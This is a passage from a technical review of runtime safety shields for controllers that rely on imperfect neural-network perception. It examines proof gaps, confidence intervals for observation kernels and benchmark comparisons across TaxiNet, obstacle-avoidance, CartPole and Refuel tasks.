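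This depends on the controller choosing its action based on the same outputs the shield uses. Suppose two actions both have a score of 0.95, and the states that forbid one are different from the states that forbid the other. A controller that also receives the raw camera image might choose the forbidden action in all of these states. Its choice would then be forbidden with probability 0.10, although the shield admitted both actions correctly. The controller in the experiments used only the last ten outputs and actions, so it didn't have this problem.

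The theorem about a whole run adds γ and the whole-table confidence λ. If the system starts in C and always takes an admitted action, then

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the system stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ λ.

At each step, the action is allowed with probability at least β, and an allowed action keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. The system therefore stays in C for one step with probability at least βγ, and for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, this bound is 0.358.

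The theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter will admit an action. If it admits none, an aircraft can usually stop and wait for help, but a system that can't stop safely needs a separate emergency plan.

### Conditioning on survival

The proof of the second theorem has a gap where it multiplies the probabilities for each step. This requires the probability that the action is allowed given both the history and that the system has stayed in C so far, but the first theorem bounds the probability given the history alone. The appendix proof uses β for both, even though learning that the system has stayed in C changes the belief.

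An example shows how this can go wrong. A vehicle has to pass 20 sections of road in fog. Exactly one section, equally likely to be any of the 20, has a hole that would wreck the vehicle. At each section the vehicle can drive on or take a safe detour. The network always produces the same output, even after a wreck. Driving on is forbidden only directly in front of the hole. Suppose the model also lists every action as allowed once the vehicle is wrecked, on the grounds that nothing worse can happen.

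The probability that the hole is in the next section is then 0.05 at every section, so driving on always has a score of 0.95. A shield with β = 0.95 allows it 20 times in a row. The formula gives a survival probability of at least 0.358, but a vehicle that drives through all 20 sections is certain to hit the hole.

The designers can fix this by changing the model so that states outside C have no allowed actions and never lead back to C. In the example, driving on would then score 0.95 at the first section. It would score 0.90 at the second, because the vehicle may already be wrecked, and the shield would block it there. The proof then works, because learning that the system has survived removes only states that contributed nothing to the score, so the probability that the action is allowed can only rise. Both conditions are easy to meet in a model with a single failure state, and a team should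 check them before citing the bound.

Another solution is to condition the belief on the robot's survival. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) discards the unsafe part of the belief before each update, because a robot that is still operating must have been safe before its latest action. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that the resulting belief differs from the ordinary one even when the observation is the same. In the road example, once a vehicle has passed the first section safely, its belief would assign a probability of 1/19 to a hole in the second. Driving on would score 0.947, and the shield would block it.

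If neither solution is possible, a weaker bound still holds:

Pr(the system stays in C for H steps) ≥ 1 − H(1 − βγ).

This bound adds up the risk of leaving C at each step and needs no assumption about unsafe states. For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, it gives zero, which matches the outcome for the vehicle in the fog. For β = 0.999, the two bounds are nearly identical, at 0.9800 and 0.9802. The gap in the proof therefore matters most at the thresholds used in the experiments.

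### Certificates and simulated runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared the certificate (βγ)^H with simulations of the TaxiNet aircraft over 20 steps and of an obstacle-avoidance task, with 50 states and only three outputs, over 25 steps. A trained controller proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, the simulation picked an admitted action at random. In the "uniform" runs, the simulator drew new emission probabilities from the intervals at every step. In the "adversarial" runs, it used one fixed kernel, chosen by a search to reduce the number of safely completed runs. Each figure comes from 200 runs, and the numbers in brackets are the share that got stuck.

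| System | β | Certificate | No failure, uniform | No failure, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 (0.120) | 0.650 (0.095) |
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 (0.215) | 0.665 (0.200) |
| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.660 (0.265) | 0.730 (0.345) |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.88 (0.65) | 0.82 (0.60) |
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.88 (0.71) | 0.90 (0.71) |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.92 (0.79) |

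The observed rates are all well above the certificates, which is consistent with the theorem. The certificates are low partly because they assume that every admitted action has a score of exactly β, when many have higher scores. They also assume that a forbidden action takes the system out of C immediately, although an aircraft that makes one wrong turn often has time to correct it.

But the runs without a failure include those that got stuck and never took the remaining steps. For TaxiNet at β = 0.95, only 39.5% of the uniform runs and 38.5% of the adversarial runs completed all 20 steps safely. In the obstacle task at the same threshold, about 14% did, which is below the certificate of 0.277. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a stuck system can still be in a safe state, but it does mean that the certificate shouldn't be read as the probability of completing the task.

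The simulations are a weak test of the guarantee for two other reasons. Every simulated kernel lay inside the intervals, so the runs couldn't measure how often real intervals miss the true rates. The adversarial search was also small, trying ten kernels in each of ten rounds with five runs per kernel. At β = 0.95, TaxiNet failed less often with the adversarial kernel than in the uniform runs (27% against 34%), though the difference may be chance. A more thorough search might find a kernel that causes many more failures.

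A failure rate of 27% to 34% in 20 steps is far too high for an aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the main cause is the network, whose outputs often leave several positions plausible, and that no shield can recover information the outputs don't contain. Raising β would give a stronger certificate, and in their tests β affected the results more than the confidence level of the intervals did. Certifying a 0.99 probability of staying safe for 20 steps with γ = 1 would require β of about 0.9995. With β at 0.95, the shield already blocked every action at some point in about a quarter to a third of the TaxiNet runs, so at 0.9995 it would probably block nearly everything.

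### Computing time

The shield has to finish its calculation before the next action. On a 48-core server processor, one step took an average of 83 milliseconds for TaxiNet and 643 milliseconds for the obstacle task. A shield that tracks a single belief took about 9 and 32 microseconds, respectively, so calculating with the envelope was roughly 9,000 and 20,000 times slower.

For a camera that takes one picture per second, 83 milliseconds is acceptable. An average of 643 milliseconds leaves little spare time, because some steps will take longer and the paper doesn't report the slowest ones. The processor in a vehicle is also likely to be less powerful.

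The envelope was too slow for the other two benchmarks, CartPole and Refuel. CartPole is a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and the version used here has 82 states. In Refuel, a vehicle has to avoid collisions and running out of fuel. From TaxiNet to the obstacle task, the number of states roughly tripled and the time per step rose almost eightfold. If the time kept growing at that rate, CartPole would need about 1.6 seconds per step, which might be tolerable for a slow vehicle but is much too long for balancing a pole.

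## Shields built on sets of possible states, and how all the shields compare

Two other shield designs avoid estimating emission probabilities. One tracks which states are still possible, and the other makes the network output a set of states instead of a single estimate.

### Tracking the states that remain possible

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) built a shield on the belief support, which is the set of states that have a probability above zero under the current belief. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells 1 to 6, and cell 6 is a staircase. Its network estimates the cell and is never off by more than one. If the first output is "3", the robot is in cell 2, 3 or 4. It moves right, to cell 3, 4 or 5. The next output is "5", which only cells 4, 5 and 6 can produce, so the robot must be in cell 4 or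 5. Another move right could take it down the stairs, so the shield blocks that move. Moving left is safe from both cells.

This reasoning uses no error rates. The sets are the same whether the network is off by one cell in 1% of pictures or in 60%, and even if a single shadow causes ten errors in a row. Changes in light or weather don't affect them either, as long as no error exceeds one cell.

The shield also has to look ahead, because a safe move can lead to a position with no safe moves left. A set of states is winning if some way of acting from it never reaches a bad state and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is winning. The method for finding the winning sets comes from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which also shows that every subset of a winning set is winning, because the robot can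 act as if it knew less than it does.

Carr and colleagues prove that a controller that takes only allowed actions never enters a bad state, however long the run, whereas the envelope shield's certificate shrinks with every step. If the controller also keeps trying every allowed action, it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but the theorem does not limit how long that takes.

For the safety part of the guarantee, the list of possible movements and outputs can be too long but not too short. An extra entry, such as an error of two cells that never happens, only makes the tracked set larger and the shield more cautious. A missing entry can remove the true state from the set. If the robot is in cell 5 and the network outputs "3", the shield keeps only cells 3 and 4 and allows the move onto the stairs. Reaching the goal requires an exact list, because a passage that doesn't exist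 could make an unreachable goal look reachable. (Carr and colleagues state these results for movements, but the safety argument works the same way for outputs.)

Test images alone can't provide a complete list of the outputs possible in each state, because the upper limit on the rate of an unseen error never reaches zero. If a cautious team therefore lists every output as possible in every state, no output can rule out any state. The design works best when engineers have another way to set a hard limit on the error, such as using a sensor with a known maximum error.

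Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid-world tasks in which the list was complete. A learning agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. The agent committed 1,867 violations when the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, and 27 when they phased it out. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same winning sets to restrict a planner that chooses its actions during the run.

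### Making the network output a set

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction, a statistical method, to the network's scores for each picture. The method turns the scores into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability.

A small calibration shows how it works. Take nine labelled images that the network didn't see in training, and write down the score it gives to the true heading in each:

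0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30, 0.12.

For 80% coverage, the cutoff is the eighth-highest score, here 0.30, because 0.8 × (number of images + 1) = 8. The set for each new image contains every heading with a score at least that high. A blurred image with scores of 0.52 for "straight", 0.36 for "left" and 0.12 for "right" gives the set {straight, left}. A sharp image with a score of 0.97 for "straight" gives {straight}.

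The 80% comes from counting ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its true heading is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true heading only if that score comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This argument still holds if the network is overconfident, because the cutoff adjusts to the network's scores, and poor scores lead to larger sets.

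The method needs little data and no model of the perception errors. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration images, and a 99.5% guarantee requires at least 199. Scarbro and colleagues had 825 images. A 16-state kernel has 256 intervals and would need about 17,500 images to reach the widths discussed earlier. The sets also depend on the individual image, while a kernel treats the output "straight" the same whether the image is sharp or blurred.

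The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. Suppose the aircraft is at the left edge of the taxiway and the network's set for the heading is {straight, left}. Turning right is safe for both headings, but going straight would take a left-pointing aircraft off the taxiway. The shield therefore allows only the right turn. If the set also contains "right", a further right turn could push the heading past 35 degrees. No action is then safe for all three headings, so the shield allows none and the aircraft is stuck.

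An action is acceptable in a state if, after it, some way of acting would keep the risk of failure over the next few steps below a limit, assuming perfect perception from then on. If the set contains the true state with probability 0.95, the actions the shield permits are acceptable in the true state with at least that probability. Scarbro and colleagues call this local safety, which guarantees little about a whole run. Over 20 steps, sets with 99.5% coverage are guaranteed only a 0.90 probability of containing the true state at every step, and sets with 95% coverage give no guarantee.

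### What exchangeability requires

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Independent images from a single source are exchangeable, but images from a system whose behaviour has changed may not be.

Suppose 10% of the calibration images show the aircraft near the edge, where the sets contain the true state 60% of the time, and the rest show it near the centre, where they do so 99% of the time. Overall coverage is

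0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951.

If a new controller spends 40% of its time near the edge, coverage falls to 0.834, even though the network performs as before in each place. A kernel would be unaffected because it has a separate row for each state. Calibrating a separate cutoff for each state would protect conformal sets from this change too, but each state would need its own calibration images.

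A shield itself causes this kind of change, because blocking actions alters which states the system visits. Scarbro and colleagues present local safety as a result of the construction in their abstract, but describe it as an aim in the body of the paper. Their calibration images come from an unshielded system that acts at random. They suggest repeatedly running the shielded system and recalibrating on new images from it, but leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee.

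The team tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the taxiing aircraft, and used PRISM to calculate the results for runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but produced larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95%, the robot could complete more runs with the conformal shield than with a shield that used only the network's single estimate, but at higher levels it completed fewer.

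### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an assumed bound on the network's errors. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), the contract gives each state a set containing every estimate the network can produce there under the environmental conditions the contract covers. If the system is safe for every estimate in those sets, the real system is safe too. The paper acknowledges that this can look circular, since the contract has to cover every state the system can reach, and those states depend on the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts at run time to infer which states are possible, then chooses the control action for the riskiest of them. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns from data a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter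 using these sets landed safely on its pad, while one without them did not. Like the support-based shield, a contract with a hard bound needs no error rates but fails if an error ever exceeds the bound.

### Five shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared their envelope with four other shields. The single-belief shield treats the measured rates as exact and tracks one belief. Forward sampling tracks up to 500 possible beliefs and uses the lowest score among them, so it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee. The current-output shield ignores history and starts from equal probabilities at every step. The last is Carr and colleagues' support-based shield.

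The benchmarks were TaxiNet, the obstacle task, CartPole and Refuel. TaxiNet's error rates came from real taxiing data. Refuel is the largest benchmark, with 344 states and 29 outputs. A trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly, so the researchers removed the outputs that directly revealed a crash or an empty tank.

They ran 200 simulations for each combination of benchmark, shield, setting and type of kernel. Each uniform run used one kernel throughout, drawn at random from the intervals, while the adversarial runs all used the kernel found by the search for failures. For each shield, the table gives the percentages of uniform runs that failed, that got stuck and that finished safely, in that order, at the threshold where the shield had its lowest failure rate.

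| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Current output | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
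| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too many sets |

Much of the difference between the shields depends on how much one output reveals about the state. In CartPole, an output nearly identifies the state, so all the shields that could run gave almost the same results. In the obstacle task, three outputs cover 50 states, so each output corresponds to many states that need different actions. A shield that ignores history has to block nearly every action or accept a high risk, while a belief built from several outputs can rule out many of those states.

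TaxiNet has as many outputs as states, but its outputs are unreliable, so the set of possible states soon contains some that need opposite turns. Scarbro and Mangal found that TaxiNet has no winning sets. The support-based shield treats all these possible states alike, even if one has a probability of 0.49 and another 0.0001.

The support-based shield had no winning sets, so it should have blocked the first action of every TaxiNet run. Scarbro and Mangal don't explain why 9% of the runs failed. They built this shield from the measured rates. If those rates include zeros for errors that never appeared in the data, the simulated kernels could produce outputs missing from the shield's list. Carr and colleagues' theorem requires a complete list, so the failures don't contradict it.

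Refuel hides the variables that determine whether danger is close, so the belief-based shields blocked most runs. At a low threshold, the current-output shield completed 97% of the uniform runs, with 3% failures and no stuck runs. The single-belief shield's best completion rate was 62%. This suggests that the trained controller was already good at avoiding danger and that the more cautious shields mostly kept it from finishing. The comparison has no runs without a shield, so it can't confirm this.

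### Fewer failures or more completed runs

When Scarbro and Mangal chose thresholds to maximise safe completions instead, the single-belief shield beat the envelope on both benchmarks where the envelope could run. On TaxiNet, it completed 63% of the uniform runs, against 53% for the envelope, and 60% of the adversarial runs, against 55.5%. On the obstacle task, it completed 42% of the uniform runs, against 31%, and 46% of the adversarial runs, against 32%.

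The envelope's advantage on failures is less certain than the table suggests. For TaxiNet, the 95% intervals around the failure rates are 20–32% for the envelope and 29–43% for the single belief. Although these intervals overlap, a direct calculation puts the difference between 1 and 19 percentage points. But each rate is the lowest across the nine thresholds tried, so luck could account for part of the gap. At β = 0.95, the envelope failed in 34% of the uniform runs and the single belief in 35.5%.

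The other results are mixed. In the uniform obstacle runs, the two intervals don't overlap, so the envelope's advantage is clearer. In the adversarial runs, the gap shrank to 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Another TaxiNet test varied the confidence level of the intervals. With adversarial kernels and β = 0.9, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief, but the single belief completed 70% of its runs and the envelope 53.5%. However, the search for adversarial kernels specifically targeted the envelope, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

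### The conformal comparison

A separate experiment compared the belief-based shields with the conformal one. It used the simulated robot's network from the 2025 study instead of the real taxiing data, so its figures can't be combined with the TaxiNet column above.

With uniform kernels, the conformal shield at 99.5% coverage failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished 2%. The envelope's lowest-failure result was 32% failed, 46% stuck and 22% safe. The single belief had 47%, 15% and 38%. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs. (Scarbro and Mangal report 200 runs for every figure, but the confidence intervals for the belief-based shields match 100.)

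These results favour the belief-based shields when the robot must finish its task. But the conformal shield used only the current picture, while the others used the whole history, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from conformal prediction. A fairer version could carry the possible states forward from step to step, as the support-based shield does, and use each new conformal set to narrow them. The researchers also tried only three coverage levels, and one between 95% and 99.5% might give a better balance.

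### Testing whether the extra caution is worth its cost

Whether the envelope is worth using depends partly on how bad a failure is compared with getting stuck. On TaxiNet with uniform kernels and β = 0.90, replacing the single belief with the envelope reduced failures from 36% to 25.5% and raised stuck runs from 1% to 21.5%. That is about two extra stuck runs for each failure avoided, so the change is worthwhile if a failure is at least twice as bad as a stuck run.

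A third option is to leave the aircraft parked. If parking is as bad as getting stuck, it is better than using the envelope once a failure is more than about three times as bad as getting stuck. The envelope is therefore the best of the three options only when a failure is between about two and three times as bad. The lowest-failure results for the obstacle task give a similar range, from about 2.7 to 3.5. For a real aircraft, leaving the taxiway is surely more than three times as bad as stopping on it, so it would be sensible to improve this network before using either shield.

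A better network could widen that range, and a fairly simple experiment would then show whether the envelope's caution is useful. Researchers would use one batch of runs to choose thresholds at which both shields get stuck equally often, then compare how often the shields fail in a fresh batch. The single-belief shield would need thresholds above 0.95, which Scarbro and Mangal didn't try. If it failed no more often than the envelope at the same stuck rate, the envelope's extra computation would provide a formal guarantee but no measurable improvement in safety.

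The simulator should draw its outputs from labelled images that neither shield has used, instead of from kernels inside the intervals. Some runs should have no shield. Reliably detecting a drop in failures from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 runs per shield. The envelope's calculations for 1,250 TaxiNet runs would take about 35 minutes, at 83 milliseconds per step and 20 steps per run.

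## Whether the intervals hold as often as claimed

Every guarantee built on a confidence set assumes that the set contains the true kernel. The whole-table confidence λ is meant to be how often this is true. Several ordinary mistakes can make the actual frequency much lower than λ, even if the light, the weather and the network have not changed since the team collected its data.

### What one missed rate does

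In the two-state example, let state 1 be a clear road, state 2 a blocked road and o the output "clear". The shield relies on a blocked road producing "clear" at most 40% of the time. Starting from a belief of at least 0.4 that the road is clear, one "clear" output raises the lowest belief to 0.538, so a shield with β = 0.5 lets the vehicle drive on. But if a blocked road really produces "clear" 60% of the time, the lowest belief is

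0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.28/0.64 = 0.4375,

and the shield should have blocked the action.

Further outputs widen the gap, because each update uses the wrong limit again.

| "Clear" outputs in a row | Lowest belief the shield calculates | Lowest belief with the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.671 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.514 |
| 5 | 0.916 | 0.590 |

After five consecutive outputs indicating a clear road, even a shield with β = 0.9 lets the vehicle go. At the true error rate, a blocked road produces five such outputs in a row about 8% of the time, but the probability under the model is at most 1%.

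Bad luck in sampling almost never causes an interval to miss the true rate by as much as 0.2. An interval of roughly 0.2–0.4 would come from 27 "clear" outputs in 90 images. If the true rate is 0.6, the probability of a count that low is less than one in 100 million. Sampling misses tend to be small. With 100 images and a true rate of 0.3, for example, the most likely interval that is too low ends at 0.292. A miss of 0.2 points to a fault in how the team collected, labelled or counted the images.

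### How the error adds up over a run

The proofs guarantee nothing when an interval misses the true probability, but a small miss can do only limited damage. The damage depends on the total variation distance between the true row of observation probabilities and the nearest row in the confidence set. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows' entries.

Imagine two copies of the system, one with the true kernel and one with the nearby admissible kernel. Both use the same controller and shield, and the same random numbers decide how they move. Two rows at distance ε have a total probability of 1 − ε in common, so it is possible to draw the outputs in pairs that agree with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the outputs agree, the copies do exactly the same thing. They agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, so their probabilities of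 staying safe differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^H.

For ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the loss is at most 0.18. A certificate of 0.358, the value for β = 0.95 over 20 steps, would fall to 0.176. To keep the loss below 0.01 over 20 steps, ε has to be below about 0.0005. For the blocked road above, ε is 0.2, so the loss over 20 steps could be as high as 0.99.

The bound assumes that the system visits the state with the bad row at every step. A more precise version multiplies each state's ε by the expected number of visits to that state and adds up the results. If a state's row is off by 0.2 but the aircraft visits that state only once in 40 runs, the loss is at most 0.005.

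These bounds apply to whole runs, so a single decision can still be badly wrong. If the table caps the rate of a dangerous confusion at 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the row is off by only 0.009. But when perception produces that output, the shield gives the dangerous state a tenth of the weight it should.

### How three papers divide the error allowance

For 95% confidence in a whole table, the error probabilities allowed for its intervals must add up to at most 0.05. Not all the papers that rely on such tables meet this condition.

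| Paper | Allowance for one interval | Confidence that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaveland and colleagues | total divided by the number of states | whole table |
| Peper and colleagues | total divided by the number of outputs | one row at a time |
| Scarbro and Mangal, theorem | any values that add up to the total | whole table |
| Scarbro and Mangal, experiments | "α = 0.05", with no division mentioned | 0.95 or nothing, depending on what α means |

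Cleaveland and colleagues need only one allowance per state because their detector has two outputs. The last line of their proof mistakenly states that the coverage probabilities of all the bins sum to at most 0.95, when for 40 bins they would sum to 39.95. The main text has the correct formula, so the result still holds. They don't report the confidence level they used for the bins in their experiments.

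For Peper and colleagues, the missing division by the number of states has a noticeable effect. Their mountain car model has 1,008 states, 11 outputs and 100 images per state. An output that appears in 50 of the 100 images gets an interval of about 0.36–0.64. With the allowance divided over all 11,088 entries, the interval would be about 0.29–0.71. (In a worked example, they also divide the counts by the 11 possible outputs instead of the four images, which gives rates of 0.09, 0.18 and 0.09 where the data show 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The formula in their algorithm uses the number of images.)

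The theorem in Scarbro and Mangal correctly divides the error allowance among the table's entries, but the paper leaves unclear whether the experiments do the same. In the theory, α is the total allowance for the table, and a separate symbol stands for the allowance of one entry. If the experiments use α the same way, 0.05 is the total, each of TaxiNet's 256 entries gets about 0.0002, and λ is 0.95. But the experimental section describes "Clopper–Pearson intervals at significance level α=0.05", which would normally mean 0.05 for each interval. The paper mentions no division by the number of entries and gives no numerical value of λ for the experiments. The text and proofs fit either reading, so only the archived code can show which is right.

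If the 0.05 is per entry, the allowances add up to 12.8, and the union bound gives λ ≥ −11.8, which is vacuous. The bound would still be vacuous if the intervals were built from TaxiNet's separate position and heading tables, because the allowances for their 34 entries would add up to 1.7.

The true λ would also be well below 0.95. Suppose 15 states each have their own independent images, and the interval for each state's most common output has an actual coverage of 95.5%. All 15 intervals then contain their true rates in about 50% of datasets (0.955^15), and requiring the intervals for the other entries to hold as well can only lower that figure.

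Scarbro and Mangal wrote the observation kernels for the obstacle task and Refuel by hand and widened them by a chosen amount of noise. They used no random dataset, so λ has no meaning for these two benchmarks, and the results can't show whether the intervals hold as often as claimed.

### Many frames from few runs

The Clopper–Pearson formula treats every image as new evidence, but video frames from one drive share the same light, road surface and approach angle. If a drive contributes m frames to a bin, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive, then n frames are worth about

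n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. This is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0 every frame counts in full, and with ρ = 1 each drive counts as one image.

The braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In each of 500 drives, the car approached the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away. The 181,000 frames are therefore about 0.58 metres apart within each drive, and a 5-metre bin contains about 8.6 frames from each drive, or 4,300 in total. The study doesn't report the correlation, so the table gives a range.

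| Correlation within a drive | Effective number of images | Actual coverage of a stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,300 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 63% |
| 1 | 500 | 50% |

Correcting for the number of bins gives little protection against correlation. With 40 bins and a total error allowance of 0.05, each interval should miss the true probability in 0.125% of datasets. At a correlation of 0.5, each would miss it in about 14%, so on average between five and six of the 40 would be wrong.

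The same study avoids the problem when it measures the safety of the whole system, because it counts one outcome per drive. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the full method's range contained the measured safety at every bin width they tried. Without the enlargement for variation inside a bin, the range contained it only when the bins were narrow, and the range from a model that treated the measured rates as exact never did. This is good evidence for the full method, if the comparison used the probability of safety, about 0.34, rather than the printed interval for collisions, but weak evidence for the intervals from the counts. In a bin where the detector succeeds 80% of the time, 4,300 independent frames give an interval of about ±0.012, and an enlargement of 0.1 or 0.2 would hide an error several times that size.

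Peper and colleagues assume in their theorem that whole trajectories are independent, but their interval formula requires the images within each state to be independent. A set of 500 independent drives meets the first condition but not the second. Their experiments largely avoid this problem because they placed the system in each tile and collected separate estimates there, 200 per tile for the waypoint agent and 100 for the mountain car. The problem would arise if someone applied the same algorithm to recorded drives.

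### Errors that last from one step to the next

Using independent images solves the counting problem, but a shield can still err even when the rates in its table are exact. The observation kernel is memoryless, so the shield gives a second "clear" output as much weight as the first.

Suppose a network outputs "clear" for 80% of clear roads and 30% of blocked ones, as in the road example, but always gives the same output for every picture of a scene. If glare hides the obstacle in the first picture, it hides it in all of them. A team that tests one picture per scene will measure both rates correctly. Starting from a belief of 0.5 that the road is clear, the first "clear" output correctly raises the belief to 0.727, and later ones add no information. But the ordinary update raises it further, to 0.877, 0.950 and then 0.981. A shield with β = 0.95 therefore lets the vehicle drive on after four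 "clear" outputs, when the probability that the road is blocked is 27%, not the 2% implied by the final belief.

The guarantee of Scarbro and Mangal allows some dependence between outputs because the kernel can change at every step. But the probability of each output, given the true state and everything seen so far, must stay inside the interval. In the glare example, once the perception system has output "clear" for a blocked road, it will do so again with probability 1, which is far outside an interval of 0.2–0.4. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because they drew each output from the kernel without regard to earlier errors.

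A team with recorded sequences can easily check this condition. It can take all the pictures of blocked roads that follow a mistaken "clear" output and compute how often the output is "clear" again. If that rate is 0.7 and the rate over all pictures of blocked roads is 0.3, the intervals are too narrow for use over several steps, however many images were used to compute them.

One way to fix the model is to add the cause of the error to the state. With separate states for a blocked road with and without glare, the belief in the example stays at 0.727, as it should. This doubles the number of rows, and the team has to label the glare and estimate how long it lasts. An alternative that takes less work is to update the belief only with pictures taken far enough apart that their errors are unrelated. The controller then has to ignore the pictures in between as well, because the guarantee holds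 only if it chooses actions using the same information as the shield.

### Reused images and wrong labels

A network usually does better on the images it was trained on than on new ones. Suppose it makes a particular mistake on 5% of new images but 1% of its training images. A team that counts 10 mistakes in 1,000 training images gets an interval of 0.5–1.8%, which excludes the 5% rate on new images. Using more training images would narrow the interval around 1% and still exclude the correct rate.

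Păsăreanu and colleagues rightly kept a separate set of images for extracting the rules of their run-time guard. For CartPole, Scarbro and Mangal trained the perception network themselves but don't describe how they divided the images between training and counting.

Intervals can also miss the true error rate more often than claimed when the same held-out images are used to choose a network and to measure its errors. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network on 100 images and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. If every version has a true error rate of 10%, each has a 2.4% chance of making 4 or fewer mistakes, which gives an interval that ends just below 10% and so misses the true rate. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chosen version has a 38% chance of having such an interval. The team can avoid this problem by counting the chosen version's errors on images that weren't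 used to choose it. Using the data to choose the bins is less risky. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest bins with equal numbers of images, which doesn't affect coverage because the bins depend only on the distances, not on whether the detector succeeded.

Wrong labels put images in the wrong row of the table. Suppose 2% of the images labelled "blocked" show clear roads, for which the network outputs "clear" 80% of the time. A true confusion rate of 0.1% then appears as 1.7%. This overestimate makes a shield more cautious about driving on. Underestimates are more worrying, and they are likely if another network produced the labels. If both networks miss the same hard obstacles, the dataset records those mistakes as correct outputs. A true error rate of 2% could appear as 1%, and with 10,000 images the interval would be about 0.8–1.2%. The interval formula does not account for these labelling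 errors, so people need to check a random sample of the labels, including images on which the two networks agree.

### The sweep of significance levels

Scarbro and Mangal tested how much the confidence level matters by repeating the TaxiNet simulations with eight values of α from 0.01 to 0.30, at shield thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At the two lower thresholds, changing α had only a modest effect on the results. At 0.9, the effect was visible but smaller than that of changing the threshold. With adversarial kernels at the 0.9 threshold, the failure rate was lowest at α = 0.025 for the envelope shield, at 0.01 for forward sampling and at 0.075 for the single-belief shield.

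The exact positions of these minimums mean little, because each rate comes from 200 runs and has an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points either way, and each minimum is the best of eight such rates. The single-belief shield also does not use the intervals, so changing α affects its results only because the simulator draws its kernels from wider or narrower intervals.

The sweep over α can't show how often the intervals contain the true rates, because every simulated kernel lay inside the intervals computed with the same α. Intervals computed with α = 0.30 would miss the true rates far more often than those computed with α = 0.01, but the simulations excluded misses at both settings.

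The sweep suggests that the shields can work with wider intervals. Lowering α from 0.30 to 0.01 makes the interval for a common output about 2.5 times as wide, and this had little effect on the shields at the lower thresholds. If the values of α are per entry, even 0.01 is too large for the union bound to guarantee anything about the whole table, since 256 × 0.01 is 2.56, which is more than 1. Getting 95% confidence in the whole table would require an α of about 0.0002 per entry, which would widen the intervals by about another 45%. That would probably have little effect at β = 0.7 or 0.8, but the effect at 0.9 or above is harder to predict.

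### Intervals that count runs

When frames are correlated, the safest remedy is to treat each run as a single data point. The table compares four ways of doing the calculation for a 5-metre bin in the braking study, assuming a detection rate of 0.8, independent runs and a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same run.

| Method | 95% interval | Valid for correlated frames? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson on all 4,300 frames | ±0.012 | no |
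| Block resampling of drives | about ±0.026 | approximately |
| Clopper–Pearson on one random frame per drive | ±0.036 | yes |
| Hoeffding on the average of each drive | ±0.061 | yes |

Block resampling draws 500 drives at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the detection rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because whole drives stay together, the interval reflects the correlation within each drive. But the method does not work for errors that never occurred, because every resample would also contain none and the interval would have zero width. It is also unreliable for the tiny allowances that a large table needs, which depend on the extreme tails of the resampled rates.

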